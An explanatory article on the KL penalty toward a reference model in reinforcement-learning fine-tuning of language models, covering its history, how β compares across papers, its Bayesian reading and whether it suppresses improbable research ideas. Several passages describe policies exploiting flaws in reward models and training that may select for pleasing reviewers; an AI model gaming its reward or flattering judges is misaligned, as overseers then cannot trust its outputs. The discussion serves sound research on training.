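# Does the KL penalty toward a reference model hold back novel research ideas?

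## What is the KL penalty, and why is it used?

The KL penalty is an amount that developers subtract from the reward when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. It grows as the model's outputs drift from those of a reference model, a frozen model that is usually an earlier version of the one being trained. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift. Researchers adopted the penalty to keep generated text readable and to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward. Some developers now train models to propose or judge research, which raises the question of whether the penalty also keeps these models close to familiar ideas.

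### From a language model to a policy

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A prompt therefore determines a probability distribution over all possible replies, and the model generates a reply by sampling from that distribution.

Developers shape the model's output distribution in stages. Pretraining adjusts the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then continues this training on a smaller set of demonstrations, such as good answers written by people. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, each reply receives a score, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The model in this last stage is called the policy.

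The score can come from people or from a program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs or small sets of replies. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply people would prefer, and use its output as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the reply, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known one or running code against tests.

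### The objective

With the penalty in place, training seeks the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a reply and r(x, y) is the reward for that reply. E stands for the average over prompts and over replies drawn from the policy. The reference model is π_ref, and the penalty coefficient β sets how much reward one unit of divergence costs. The divergence itself is an average log-ratio:

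KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log( π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x) ) ], with y drawn from π

Natural logarithms give the answer in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits (one bit is 0.693 nats).

Suppose a prompt asks for a research proposal and only two replies are possible. The reference model gives the familiar proposal a probability of 0.9 and the unusual one 0.1. Training moves the policy to an even split. The divergence is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats (0.74 bits). With β at 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.051 from the reward. Because the move shifts 0.4 of the probability to the unusual proposal, it offsets the penalty only if that proposal scores at least about 0.13 higher than the familiar one. A policy that always gave the unusual proposal would have a divergence of 2.30 nats from the reference model, compared with 0.105 for one that always gave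 the familiar proposal.

The KL divergence is not a true distance, because it depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping them in the even-split case gives 0.368 nats instead of 0.511. The objective uses the order that averages over the policy's replies, so the penalty is large where the policy often produces something that the reference model almost never would. A real model has too many possible replies to sum over, so the usual shortcut is to sample replies from the policy, look up their probabilities under both models, and average the difference of the logs. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives code for this.

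### Why researchers added it

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) was the first paper to apply the penalty to a pretrained sequence generator, and used it to generate novel melodies and drug-like molecules. A recurrent network trained on existing melodies produced tunes that lacked overall structure. Rules of music theory could serve as a reward, but no set of rules captures everything that makes a tune good. So the method rewarded the network for following the rules and penalized it for diverging from its original version. The penalty preserved what the network had learned from data while the reward corrected its faults.

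*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and to rewards learned from human comparisons. The penalty keeps some randomness in the outputs and keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. The paper's style tasks also relied on it for coherence, because the labellers judged only whether a continuation was happy or vivid. Without the penalty, a policy rewarded for positive sentiment produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

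A bug in the same project showed that the penalty preserved only the fluency of the text. The bug flipped the sign of the reward, but the penalty still pulled the model toward natural language. The model therefore produced fluent text of the kind that labellers had instructions to rate lowest.

In later work, the main reason for the penalty became keeping the reward model's scores valid. A reward model learns from comparisons among texts that existing models wrote. Its scores for texts unlike those are extrapolations, and training will push the policy toward whatever replies the reward model overrates. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) says the penalty serves both to keep the policy's outputs close to those the reward model was trained on and to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. Its reference model was fine-tuned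 on human-written summaries, whereas earlier work had used the raw pretrained model.

InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, brought this method to general-purpose assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes fine-tuning the model on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, training a reward model on rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, and then applying reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts with a KL penalty at every token. The penalty's stated aim was to limit over-optimization, in which the measured reward keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving or begun to fall.

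### Practice in 2025 and 2026

According to Lambert's book, the KL penalty is the most popular form of control in RLHF, and most implementations use it as of 2026, usually with an instruction-tuned model as the reference. Work closely related to research ideas uses it too. *ReviewGuard* (2026) trains a model for peer review with long-term scientific impact in view, and it applies a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 toward a frozen model to prevent over-optimization.

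RLVR has moved away from the KL penalty. In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert describes current practice as a small fixed β or, in many recipes for reasoning models, no KL term at all. He lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained without one, and attributes the change to verifiable rewards being much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and mathematics problems, instead attributes the omission to memory limits, because the policy and the reference model would not fit together on two GPUs.

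*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, covers both settings. The model's main reinforcement-learning stage combines rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks with a reward model for general tasks, and the objective includes a KL term. The DeepSeek team found that the best strength for the KL penalty varies by domain, and that in mathematics a weak penalty, or none, can give better results.

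Which of these practices applies to research depends on what the model produces. A program can check a proof or test whether code runs faster, but no program can verify that a research proposal is promising, so a learned judge has to score it. Training on ideas is therefore closer to RLHF, where the penalty is most common and best justified.

Some recipes use a different KL term, which limits the policy's drift from the recent snapshot of itself that generated the current batch of replies. The snapshot is updated as the policy trains, so this term slows each step without tying the policy to where it started. The worry about novelty concerns the penalty toward a fixed reference model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the snapshot term in a comparison run, with β at 0.04. Without it, training collapsed when reward was sparse. Lambert's lecture suggests that attention in 2026 has shifted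 to this kind of term, particularly for models that use tools over many steps.

### Why β is hard to compare across papers

A β of 0.1 in one paper doesn't necessarily mean a stronger penalty than a β of 0.01 in another. The most obvious reason is that rewards can be on different scales. Multiplying every reward and β by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, because only the ratio of reward to β matters. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model to a variance of 1 on the reference model's outputs, so a β of 0.1 subtracted a tenth of a standard deviation from the reward for each nat of KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues used log-odds, in which a gap of one unit means that the reward model predicts people will prefer the higher-scoring summary about 73% of the time. When a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a β of 0.1 subtracts a tenth of the reward for a correct answer per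 nat. The best value can also change within one project. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports a β of 0.05, lowered to 0.0325 for larger reward models because those runs did better with a weaker penalty.

The training algorithm can also rescale the reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common choice, samples a group of replies to each prompt, scores them and subtracts the group's average score from each score. In its original form, it then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, σ. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes a reply more or less likely. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that for large groups, dividing by σ has the same effect as multiplying β by σ.

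This correction is substantial. With rewards of 0 and 1, σ is 0.5 on a prompt that the policy answers correctly half the time and about 0.1 on one that it answers correctly 1% of the time. A nominal β of 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun cite as the default in a popular training library in early 2025, then acts like 0.02 on the first prompt and 0.004 on the second. The penalty is weakest on prompts that the policy nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right. Neither *DeepSeek-V3.2* nor *Aryabhata 2* divides by σ, so the correction does not apply to them.

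Algorithms also differ in where they apply the penalty. RLHF with PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, subtracts it from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises directly. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) analyses how this choice affects the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model. The simplest estimate of the divergence, the log-ratio of the sampled tokens, gives the correct gradient when it is part of the reward. In the loss, its gradient averages to zero, because the software differentiates the estimate but not the sampling that produced it. Whatever the value of β, the penalty should then have no effect except to add noise, and several of the paper's runs in this configuration became unstable.

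GRPO normally uses a different estimate, which has an effect, but not quite the intended one. Vojnovic and Yun found that when the sampling policy and the current policy coincide, the estimate's gradient matches that of the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped. The DeepSeek team reweighted the estimate to remove this bias. So β can multiply different quantities in two papers that both report a "KL penalty".

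| Work | β | What the reward is measured in | What the policy is held near | Where the penalty enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 0.1 and 0.03 | standard deviations of the reward model's score | pretrained model | reward |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | 0.05 or 0.0325 | reward-model score | supervised fine-tuned model | reward |
| *ReviewGuard* | 0.1 | advantage within a group | frozen first-stage model | loss |
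| *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO comparison | 0.04 | advantage divided by σ | latest sampling snapshot | loss |

The divergence a run actually reaches is a better quantity to compare than β, though few papers report it. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, so for some experiments they set a target divergence and adjusted β until the policy reached it. For happy continuations of 24 tokens, the target was 10 nats. At that divergence, a typical output is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, so even a strictly enforced penalty can leave the policy a good deal of room to differ from the reference model.

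### What "novel" can mean

A research idea can be novel in three senses. The reference model may give little probability to any wording of it. It may be new to the field, meaning that nobody has proposed it before. Or it may be new to the field and also correct, or at least worth someone's time.

An idea can easily be novel in one of these senses but not in another. A forgotten theorem from an obscure journal may be improbable to the model without being new. Running a standard method on a dataset released last month may be new to the field even if it is the first thing the model would suggest. Most improbable text is noise, like the gibberish from the sentiment experiment, which presumably nobody had written before. The formula for the penalty contains only the two models' probabilities, so the penalty responds to novelty in the first sense and doesn't measure the other two.

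A reference model learns from what people have already written, so it may rate the ideas that would move a field forward as very improbable. The KL penalty would then reduce the policy's reward for proposing them, and a familiar idea with a slightly lower score might get more reward overall. If the reference model gives an idea a probability of one in a billion, a policy that always proposed it would have a KL divergence of 20.7 nats from the reference model. At a β of 0.1, the penalty would be 2.1 units of reward, about twice the reward for a correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. For this to hold back real research, good ideas have to be improbable on something like that scale, the reward function has to score them highly when they appear, and the policy has to sample them occasionally, since training cannot reinforce a reply that never comes up.

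## In what sense is training with the penalty Bayesian inference?

For any reward, reference model and penalty weight β, an exact formula gives the policy that maximises reward minus penalty. It has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating a belief on evidence, with the reference model as the prior. If the similarity goes beyond the formulas, penalising an improbable idea is ordinary caution, since unlikely claims need stronger evidence. Otherwise, the penalty needs a different justification.

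### Deriving the optimal policy

Take a single prompt, so that only the reply y varies. Written as sums over all possible replies, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] )

This would be −β times a KL divergence if the quantity in square brackets were a probability distribution. Its values don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their total, Z, fixes that:

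π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Replacing the bracket with Z π*(y) gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy π appears only in the second term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the only optimal policy. If a network can't represent π*, then among the distributions it can represent, the one with the smallest KL divergence to π* has the highest objective.

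Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this result as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood (the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true) and rescales the products to add up to 1. Here π_ref is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood and π* is the posterior. On this view, training with the penalty is variational inference, a standard technique that searches a limited family of distributions for the one closest to a posterior.

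The argument for the Bayesian view starts with training without the penalty. If one reply has the highest reward, the best policy gives that reply every time, even if the reward is perfect and training has explored every possibility. Better rewards and more exploration would therefore not restore variety. With the penalty, the target is a distribution over replies.

A likelihood has to be the probability of something, so Korbak and his co-authors invent a yes-or-no event, "this output is optimal", and define its probability as exp(r). Rewards must therefore be zero or less, since a probability can't exceed 1. If rewards have an upper limit, a developer can always meet this condition by subtracting a constant from every reward, which leaves π* unchanged. This approach comes from an older research programme called control as inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as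 Probabilistic Inference*, gives the standard account and credits the underlying connection to earlier work by Todorov, Ziebart, Kappen and Toussaint.

Levine shows that the equivalence is exact when actions have predictable results. Text generation qualifies, since choosing a token just adds it to the text. But when a model runs experiments, the results are uncertain, so conditioning on success also means assuming good luck, and the resulting policy may take extreme risks for a small chance of a high reward. Levine uses variational inference to remove this bias.

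### Three ideas at two settings of β

Suppose a prompt has three possible replies: a familiar idea, a less common one and a rare one, with the highest reward going to the rare one. Multiplying each reply's reference probability by exp(r/β) gives its weight, and dividing that weight by the sum of all three gives the reply's probability under the optimal policy.

| Idea | Reference probability | Reward | Weight, β = 0.5 | Optimal probability, β = 0.5 | Weight, β = 0.1 | Optimal probability, β = 0.1 |
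|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.900 | 0.2 | 1.343 | 0.83 | 6.65 | 0.15 |
| Less common | 0.099 | 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.17 | 14.69 | 0.34 |
| Rare | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 22.03 | 0.51 |

At β = 0.5, the rare idea's probability rises almost fivefold, but the idea remains rare. At β = 0.1, it accounts for about half of all replies. Its share doesn't rise to 100% because the increase in the penalty would outweigh the extra reward. Always giving the rare idea yields an objective of 0.31, compared with 0.38 for the optimal mixture and 0.23 for leaving the reference model unchanged.

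These numbers can also be read as Bayesian inference. Subtracting 1 from each reward makes exp(r/β) a probability. At β = 0.5, the "evidence" has probability 0.20 under the familiar idea, 0.37 under the less common one and 1 under the rare one. At β = 0.1, the first two probabilities fall to 0.0003 and 0.007. The same rewards therefore count as much stronger evidence when the penalty is weaker.

### When the reward is right or wrong

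The Bayesian reading is most natural when a correct reply earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Let A be the fraction of the reference model's replies that are correct. The optimal policy is then correct with probability

A exp(1/β) / ( 1 − A + A exp(1/β) )

As β approaches zero, this approaches 1. The probability of each wrong reply approaches zero, and the probability of each correct reply approaches π_ref(y)/A. The limit is the reference model conditioned on being right, which is the distribution you would get by sampling from the reference model and discarding every wrong reply. The evidence is also no longer imaginary, because it is now the fact that the reply passed the check.

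*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calculates the β at which the optimal policy is right 90% of the time. It is about 0.45 if the reference model is right half the time, and about 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time. The same formula gives 0.044 for a reference model that is right once in a billion replies. With that reference model and β = 0.1, the optimal policy would be right only about once in 45,000 replies. The optimal policy can therefore favour even extremely improbable answers, but the less probable they are under the reference model, the smaller β must be.

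When β is exactly zero, every policy that is always right earns the maximum reward, whether it gives one correct answer or thousands, so the objective doesn't favour any of them over the others. With any positive β, however small, the objective favours the one among these policies that keeps the reference model's spread of correct answers. Many recipes for training reasoning models drop the penalty and so lose this preference.

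### How close training gets to the target

Dymetman tested the small-β case on a model small enough to calculate exactly. It writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, which gives 27 possible sequences. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, and about 35% of the reference model's sequences are correct. The policy must choose the last token knowing only the middle one, so it can't fully represent the target. Real networks may face a similar limit, since some simple checks define targets that no standard language model can match.

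Training put 97% of the probability on three of the nine correct sequences when β was 0.2, and on only one when β was 0.1. Dymetman measured the gap to the target by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The gap settled near 0.67 at small β, although another policy of the same restricted kind came within about 0.37 of the target. However, a policy that Dymetman fitted to spread over the whole target produced a correct sequence only 39% of the time.

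The restriction on the policy was only part of the cause. Training at small β still collapsed when Dymetman removed the restriction so that the policy could represent the target exactly. Early in training, the pull toward correctness is so strong that the policy concentrates on one answer before it gets near the target. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially.

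No one has computed this distance for a large language model, which has too many possible replies to list. But researchers can test the theory's prediction that a policy matching the conditioned reference model would solve, on its first attempt, any problem that the reference model ever solves. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and tested it on 200 held-out problems. The model trained using GRPO without a penalty solved more problems than the original model when each had one attempt, but by 16 attempts the original model had solved more. Training had made many problems of medium difficulty easy for the model, but it had also stopped solving some of the hard ones.

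With β at 0.1, all but three of the hard problems stayed solvable, but this run improved success rates on fewer problems than the unpenalised run. According to the formula, a policy with this β should succeed more than 99% of the time on a problem the reference model solves in 1% of attempts. Part of the shortfall is presumably a failure to generalise, because the test problems weren't in the training set.

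Both experiments suggest that the formula may not reliably predict what happens to rare ideas. The optimal policy keeps all correct answers in their original proportions to one another, whereas a trained policy can lose the uncommon ones. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute this loss to the direction of the KL divergence between the policy and the target, which heavily penalises a policy for giving replies the target rules out but barely penalises it for omitting some that the target includes. In Dymetman's toy model, too small a β triggered the loss, and in the Lean experiment, the stronger penalty preserved variety.

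### Is the reference model a prior?

So far the Bayesian reading rests only on algebra, which also supports a different reading. Levine points out that a non-uniform prior can be included in the reward. With the KL penalty, the objective becomes the average of r(y) + β log π_ref(y), plus β times the policy's entropy (a measure of how varied its replies are). A developer who rewarded the model for familiar wording and for variety in these amounts would get exactly the same optimal policy. Few people would call a bonus for familiar wording a belief, so the formula alone doesn't determine what the reference model's probabilities mean.

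*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a pretrained model as predicting what a "camera" will show, where the camera is the whole process that collects training text. The model's probabilities are about which texts get written and end up in the data, so a popular mistake can be far more probable than a correct result that nobody has published. If a reference model has been fine-tuned on demonstrations, its probabilities also reflect what the people writing the demonstrations chose to say.

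Another difference is that a prior usually divides a total probability of 1 among rival hypotheses, only one of which is true, while the reference model divides it among research ideas, many of which can be good at once. If a field has 10,000 equally promising open questions and the reference model has no favourites, each question gets a probability of 0.0001. That probability is low because there are so many questions, and it isn't evidence against any of them.

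The likelihood raises a separate problem. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) proves that updating a distribution by an exponentiated loss gives an ordinary Bayesian belief only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. Otherwise the result is a "decision posterior", which describes how to act given some preferences and need not describe what to believe. A reward is a loss with its sign reversed, and a reviewer's score of 7 out of 10 isn't the log-probability of any particular event. Defining an event whose probability is exp(r) makes the mathematics work, but doesn't mean anyone has observed that event.

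Developers could build a reward that, unlike a conventional preference score, can be interpreted as the log probability that an output has some property. Hubinger and his co-authors suggest asking people for that probability and using its logarithm as the reward. If reviewers gave a proposal a 60% chance of working, its reward would be ln 0.6, or −0.51. With β at 1, the optimal policy would be the reference model conditioned on the proposal working, as far as the reviewers can judge.

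Some statisticians don't think Bayesian inference requires a likelihood. *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013) argues that a loss function can validly connect a prior to data, with ordinary Bayesian updating as a special case. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that the resulting distribution makes the best trade-off between expected loss and KL divergence from the prior. Training with the penalty makes the same trade-off. The resulting distribution can also have generalisation guarantees, but these concern parameters estimated from data. The 2026 paper declines to extend them to its own distribution over outputs, and extending them to a distribution over research proposals would also need a separate argument.

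Even on this broader view, the developer decides how much the evidence counts by choosing β, whereas in ordinary Bayesian inference the model of the data determines this. In the three-idea example, moving from β = 0.5 to β = 0.1 raises each likelihood to the fifth power, as though four more independent judges had returned the same scores, even though nobody has learned anything new about the ideas. Korbak and his co-authors acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on such choices.

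The posterior is also a poor guide to which idea is worth trying. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows this with a choice among many actions. One action gives a reward of 1, and all but one of the others give slightly less. The last action's reward is fixed but unknown, and is equally likely to be 2 or −2. Anyone who will choose more than a few times should usually try this uncertain action early, since one trial reveals whether it is the best. But its expected reward is zero, so with ten actions, a uniform prior and β at 0.5, the inference formula selects it only about 1.5% of the time, even though it has a 50% chance of being the best. Speculative research often has this profile. If a judge scores proposals by their expected value, the resulting "posterior" will undervalue those whose main benefit is learning whether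 the idea works.

### What the reference model does know

Defenders of the Bayesian view can reply that frequency in text is still evidence of quality. People tend to write down what they have some reason to believe, and others repeat what turns out to be useful. Across all possible text, frequency and quality must be strongly correlated, since most improbable text is noise. A learned reward model also makes mistakes, so a sensible Bayesian wouldn't trust its scores without some prior.

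A small calculation shows how much a prior can matter. Suppose a judge approves 90% of good proposals and 1% of bad ones. If one in ten familiar-looking proposals is good, an approved one is good about 91% of the time. If only one in 10,000 strange-looking proposals is good, an approved one is good less than 1% of the time. It is therefore correct to distrust an approved strange-looking proposal here, but there would be no reason to if the judge never approved bad ones.

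The prior in this calculation, however, is the proportion of good proposals of each kind, while the KL penalty uses the probability that the reference model assigns to the text. The reply succeeds to the extent that this probability corresponds to that proportion. It surely does when comparing sense with nonsense. But when comparing two coherent proposals, one on a fashionable topic and one on a neglected topic, the difference in text probability may mostly reflect how many people have written about each. The case for treating the reference model as a prior is weakest for this kind of comparison, which is the one that matters for novel research.

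Another defence treats the prior as the reference model's predictions about text, and the reward as selecting a condition, such as "a proposal that experts rate highly". A commenter on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, the forum version of the 2022 paper, argued that staying close to existing data is principled if the aim is to extract a conditional distribution from a good predictor. An idea that is improbable in general may be much more probable under the right condition, just as a winning chess move is more common in grandmasters' games than in all games.

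Hubinger and colleagues call a version of this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, RLHF produces a predictive model that applies some condition to the pretrained distribution, rather than, say, an agent pursuing high reward. They consider it "plausible, but uncertain". A KL penalty would help make it true if the 2022 result held in practice. They see the loss of variety in trained models as a sign that practice departs from the theory, since a model that had only been conditioned would keep the variety.

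Even if the hypothesis is true, developers don't choose the condition directly, and many conditions fit the same rewards. Training on reviewers' scores might select for "this proposal is good", "this proposal appeals to these reviewers", or "the author of this proposal wants to please". A predictor of text can only condition on things that show up in text, and a favourable review shows up there more reliably than an idea's merit. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes a more direct method, which trains the model from the start to predict text given a quality score. The developer can then ask for a high score explicitly, although the condition is still only as good as the scorer.

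## Does the penalty suppress improbable ideas more than probable ones?

If two ideas earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the odds between them the same as in the reference model. An improbable idea needs a higher reward than a familiar one to become equally likely, and the extra reward it needs grows with the logarithm of how many times less probable it was under that model. Whether this holds back good research depends on the rewards.

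### The odds between two ideas

The optimal policy multiplies each reply's reference probability by exp(r/β) and divides the result by a total, Z. Because Z is the same for all replies to a prompt, it cancels out of the ratio between any two of them. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, build their analysis on this ratio. For two replies a and b,

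log( π*(a) / π*(b) ) = log( π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β

The left side is the log-odds of a against b under the optimal policy. The right side is the log-odds of a against b under the reference model, plus the difference in their rewards divided by β. The penalty coefficient β therefore changes how much the reward difference counts, but not the reference model's contribution.

The formula compares two exact texts, but it also works for two ideas if every wording of an idea earns the same reward. In that case, we can add up the reference probabilities of each idea's wordings and use the totals in place of π_ref(a) and π_ref(b). *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) similarly extends its analysis from individual solutions to solution strategies, assuming that the mix of solutions within each strategy stays fixed.

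### When both ideas earn the same reward

If two replies earn equal rewards, the last term is zero, so their odds stay at the reference value for any positive β. Suppose 90% of the reference model's replies are wrong, 9% give a familiar correct answer and 1% give an unusual correct answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives the familiar answer about 90% of the time and the unusual one about 10%. Both are about ten times as likely as before, so the familiar answer is still nine times as likely as the unusual one, and lowering β further barely changes either probability.

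GX-Chen and colleagues tested this with a simulated policy that chooses among 100 options. The reference distribution made one correct option 15 times as likely as another equally correct one, and training reproduced that ratio. In runs with β between 0.0001 and 0.25, the rarer option never became the more likely of the two. The researchers rule out poor exploration as the reason, since a small change in the rewards made the rarer option more likely.

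They count this as a failure because, by their definition, a good policy gives high probability to every high-reward answer. That standard is fair for a model meant to generate many different ideas. But in this case the penalty preserves an existing imbalance rather than creating or worsening one.

In absolute terms, a rare correct answer can gain a lot of probability by displacing wrong ones. When a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the formula adds 1/β to the log-odds of a correct answer against a wrong one. No answer can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was, or about 22,000 times at β = 0.1 and 485 million times at β = 0.05. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) tested an image model that its developers had trained with a small KL penalty. With 128 attempts per prompt, it solved 20 prompts that the original model had missed. The original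 model solved half of those 20 when it had 1,024 attempts, so at least some of the gain came from making rare successes frequent.

Trained policies can also fall short of the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both answers equally. The optimal policy would give 1s and 2s in the same ratio as the original model. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers. Most of these runs settled on 1, which the original model gave more often. A very lopsided original ratio could explain the runs that settled on 1, but not any that settled on 2.

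Huang and colleagues likewise saw GRPO runs lose accuracy abruptly, with or without a KL penalty, and link the drop to the loss of distinct solution strategies. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that maximising expected reward itself produces such narrowing, so weak regularisation and insufficient exploration don't fully explain it. If so, a rare idea can disappear during training even though the optimal policy under the penalised objective would still give it some probability.

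### How large a lead an improbable idea needs

When the rewards differ, an improbable idea a becomes exactly as likely as a more probable idea b if

r(a) − r(b) = β log( π_ref(b) / π_ref(a) )

GX-Chen and colleagues use this equation to design a correction called MARA, which raises the rewards of good but improbable replies by the missing amount.

Suppose the reference model proposes idea a once in 100 million replies and idea b once in 100. Idea b is then a million times as probable, a difference of 13.8 nats in log probability. At β = 0.05, a becomes as probable as b if its reward is 0.69 higher. At β = 0.001, its reward needs to be only 0.014 higher. The table shows how much more reward ideas of different rarity need to match the same 1-in-100 idea.

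| Reference probability of the rarer idea | Gap in nats | Lead needed, β = 0.1 | Lead needed, β = 0.05 | Lead needed, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.005 |
| 1 in 1 million | 9.2 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.009 |
| 1 in 100 million | 13.8 | 1.38 | 0.69 | 0.014 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 18.4 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 0.018 |

The required lead grows slowly as ideas become rarer. The idea in the bottom row is a million times rarer than the one in the top row but requires only four times the lead.

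How hard a given lead is to achieve depends on what the reward measures. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a lead of 1.38 is impossible, so at β = 0.1, or any β above 0.072, the 1-in-100-million idea can't catch up even if it scores 1 and the familiar idea scores 0. If the difference in reward is instead the log-odds that people prefer one reply to the other, as it was for Stiennon and colleagues, a lead of 0.69 means people choose the rare idea about two times out of three, and a lead of 1.38 means they choose it four times out of five. Plenty of good ideas could meet that standard, provided the reward model scores them accurately.

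A rare idea can become as likely as a familiar one and still be uncommon, since the familiar idea may account for only 1% of replies. Huang and colleagues calculate how large a lead in reward the best option needs to make up almost all replies. If everything else ties for second place, an idea that starts at 1 in 100 million needs a lead of 20.6 times β, or 1.03 at β = 0.05, to make up 90% of replies. An idea that starts at 1 in 100 needs 6.8 times β, or 0.34.

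GX-Chen and colleagues also tested the equation in their 100-option simulation, using a reward function with two peaks. One peak had a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of about −4.05 (a probability of 1.7%). The other had a reward of 1.0 and a log reference probability of about −5.95 (0.26%). The higher peak's reward is greater by 0.25 and its log reference probability is lower by 1.9 nats, so the two peaks should be equally likely after training when β is 0.25/1.9, or about 0.132. As predicted, the trained policy gave a higher probability to the lower-reward peak at β = 0.15 and to the higher-reward peak at β = 0.10.

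Near the switch, the policy keeps both peaks. By the formula, the better peak is 0.8 times as likely as the other at β = 0.15 and 1.8 times as likely at β = 0.10. At β = 0.01, it is about ten billion times as likely, so the policy almost never samples from the other peak.

This result confirms that training can reach the optimum in an easy case. The simulated policy began with equal probabilities for all 100 options and trained for 3,000 steps on batches of 32 samples, so it had many chances to try every option. A language model usually starts from the reference model, and could train for a long time without ever sampling a 1-in-100-million idea.

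### What changes if the penalty runs the other way

The usual penalty averages the log-ratio over the policy's own replies, which researchers call the reverse KL divergence. The forward KL divergence averages over the reference model's replies instead:

KL(π_ref ‖ π) = E[ log( π_ref(y) / π(y) ) ], with y drawn from π_ref

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes reverse KL as discouraging replies that are unlikely under the reference model, and forward KL as discouraging giving too little probability to replies that the reference model supports. Suppose a policy devotes 10% of its replies to one idea and scales down everything else by the same factor. If the idea had a probability of 1 in 100 under the reference model, the reverse KL divergence is 0.14 nats, and if it had a probability of 1 in 100 million, the divergence is 1.52 nats. The forward KL divergence changes much less, from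 0.07 nats in the first case to 0.11 in the second.

The optimal policy also takes a different form, which both GX-Chen and colleagues and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derive:

π_fwd(y) = β π_ref(y) / ( Λ − r(y) )

Here Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two replies with the same reward have the same denominator, so their odds again stay at the reference value for any β. Switching to forward KL therefore does not help a novel idea that scores no higher than a familiar one.

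A forward penalty makes a large difference when the novel idea scores higher. If every other reply scores the same as the familiar 1-in-100 idea, the 1-in-100-million idea needs a lead of about 1.01 times β to become as likely as the familiar one, compared with 13.8 times β under the usual penalty. At β = 0.05, that is 0.05 instead of 0.69. Making the idea another thousand times rarer adds almost nothing to the lead it needs under the forward penalty. Huang and colleagues' bound implies that a lead of 10 times β is always enough for the best option to reach 90% of replies, however improbable it was. For the 1-in-100 idea, though, that is more than the 6.8 times β that the usual penalty requires.

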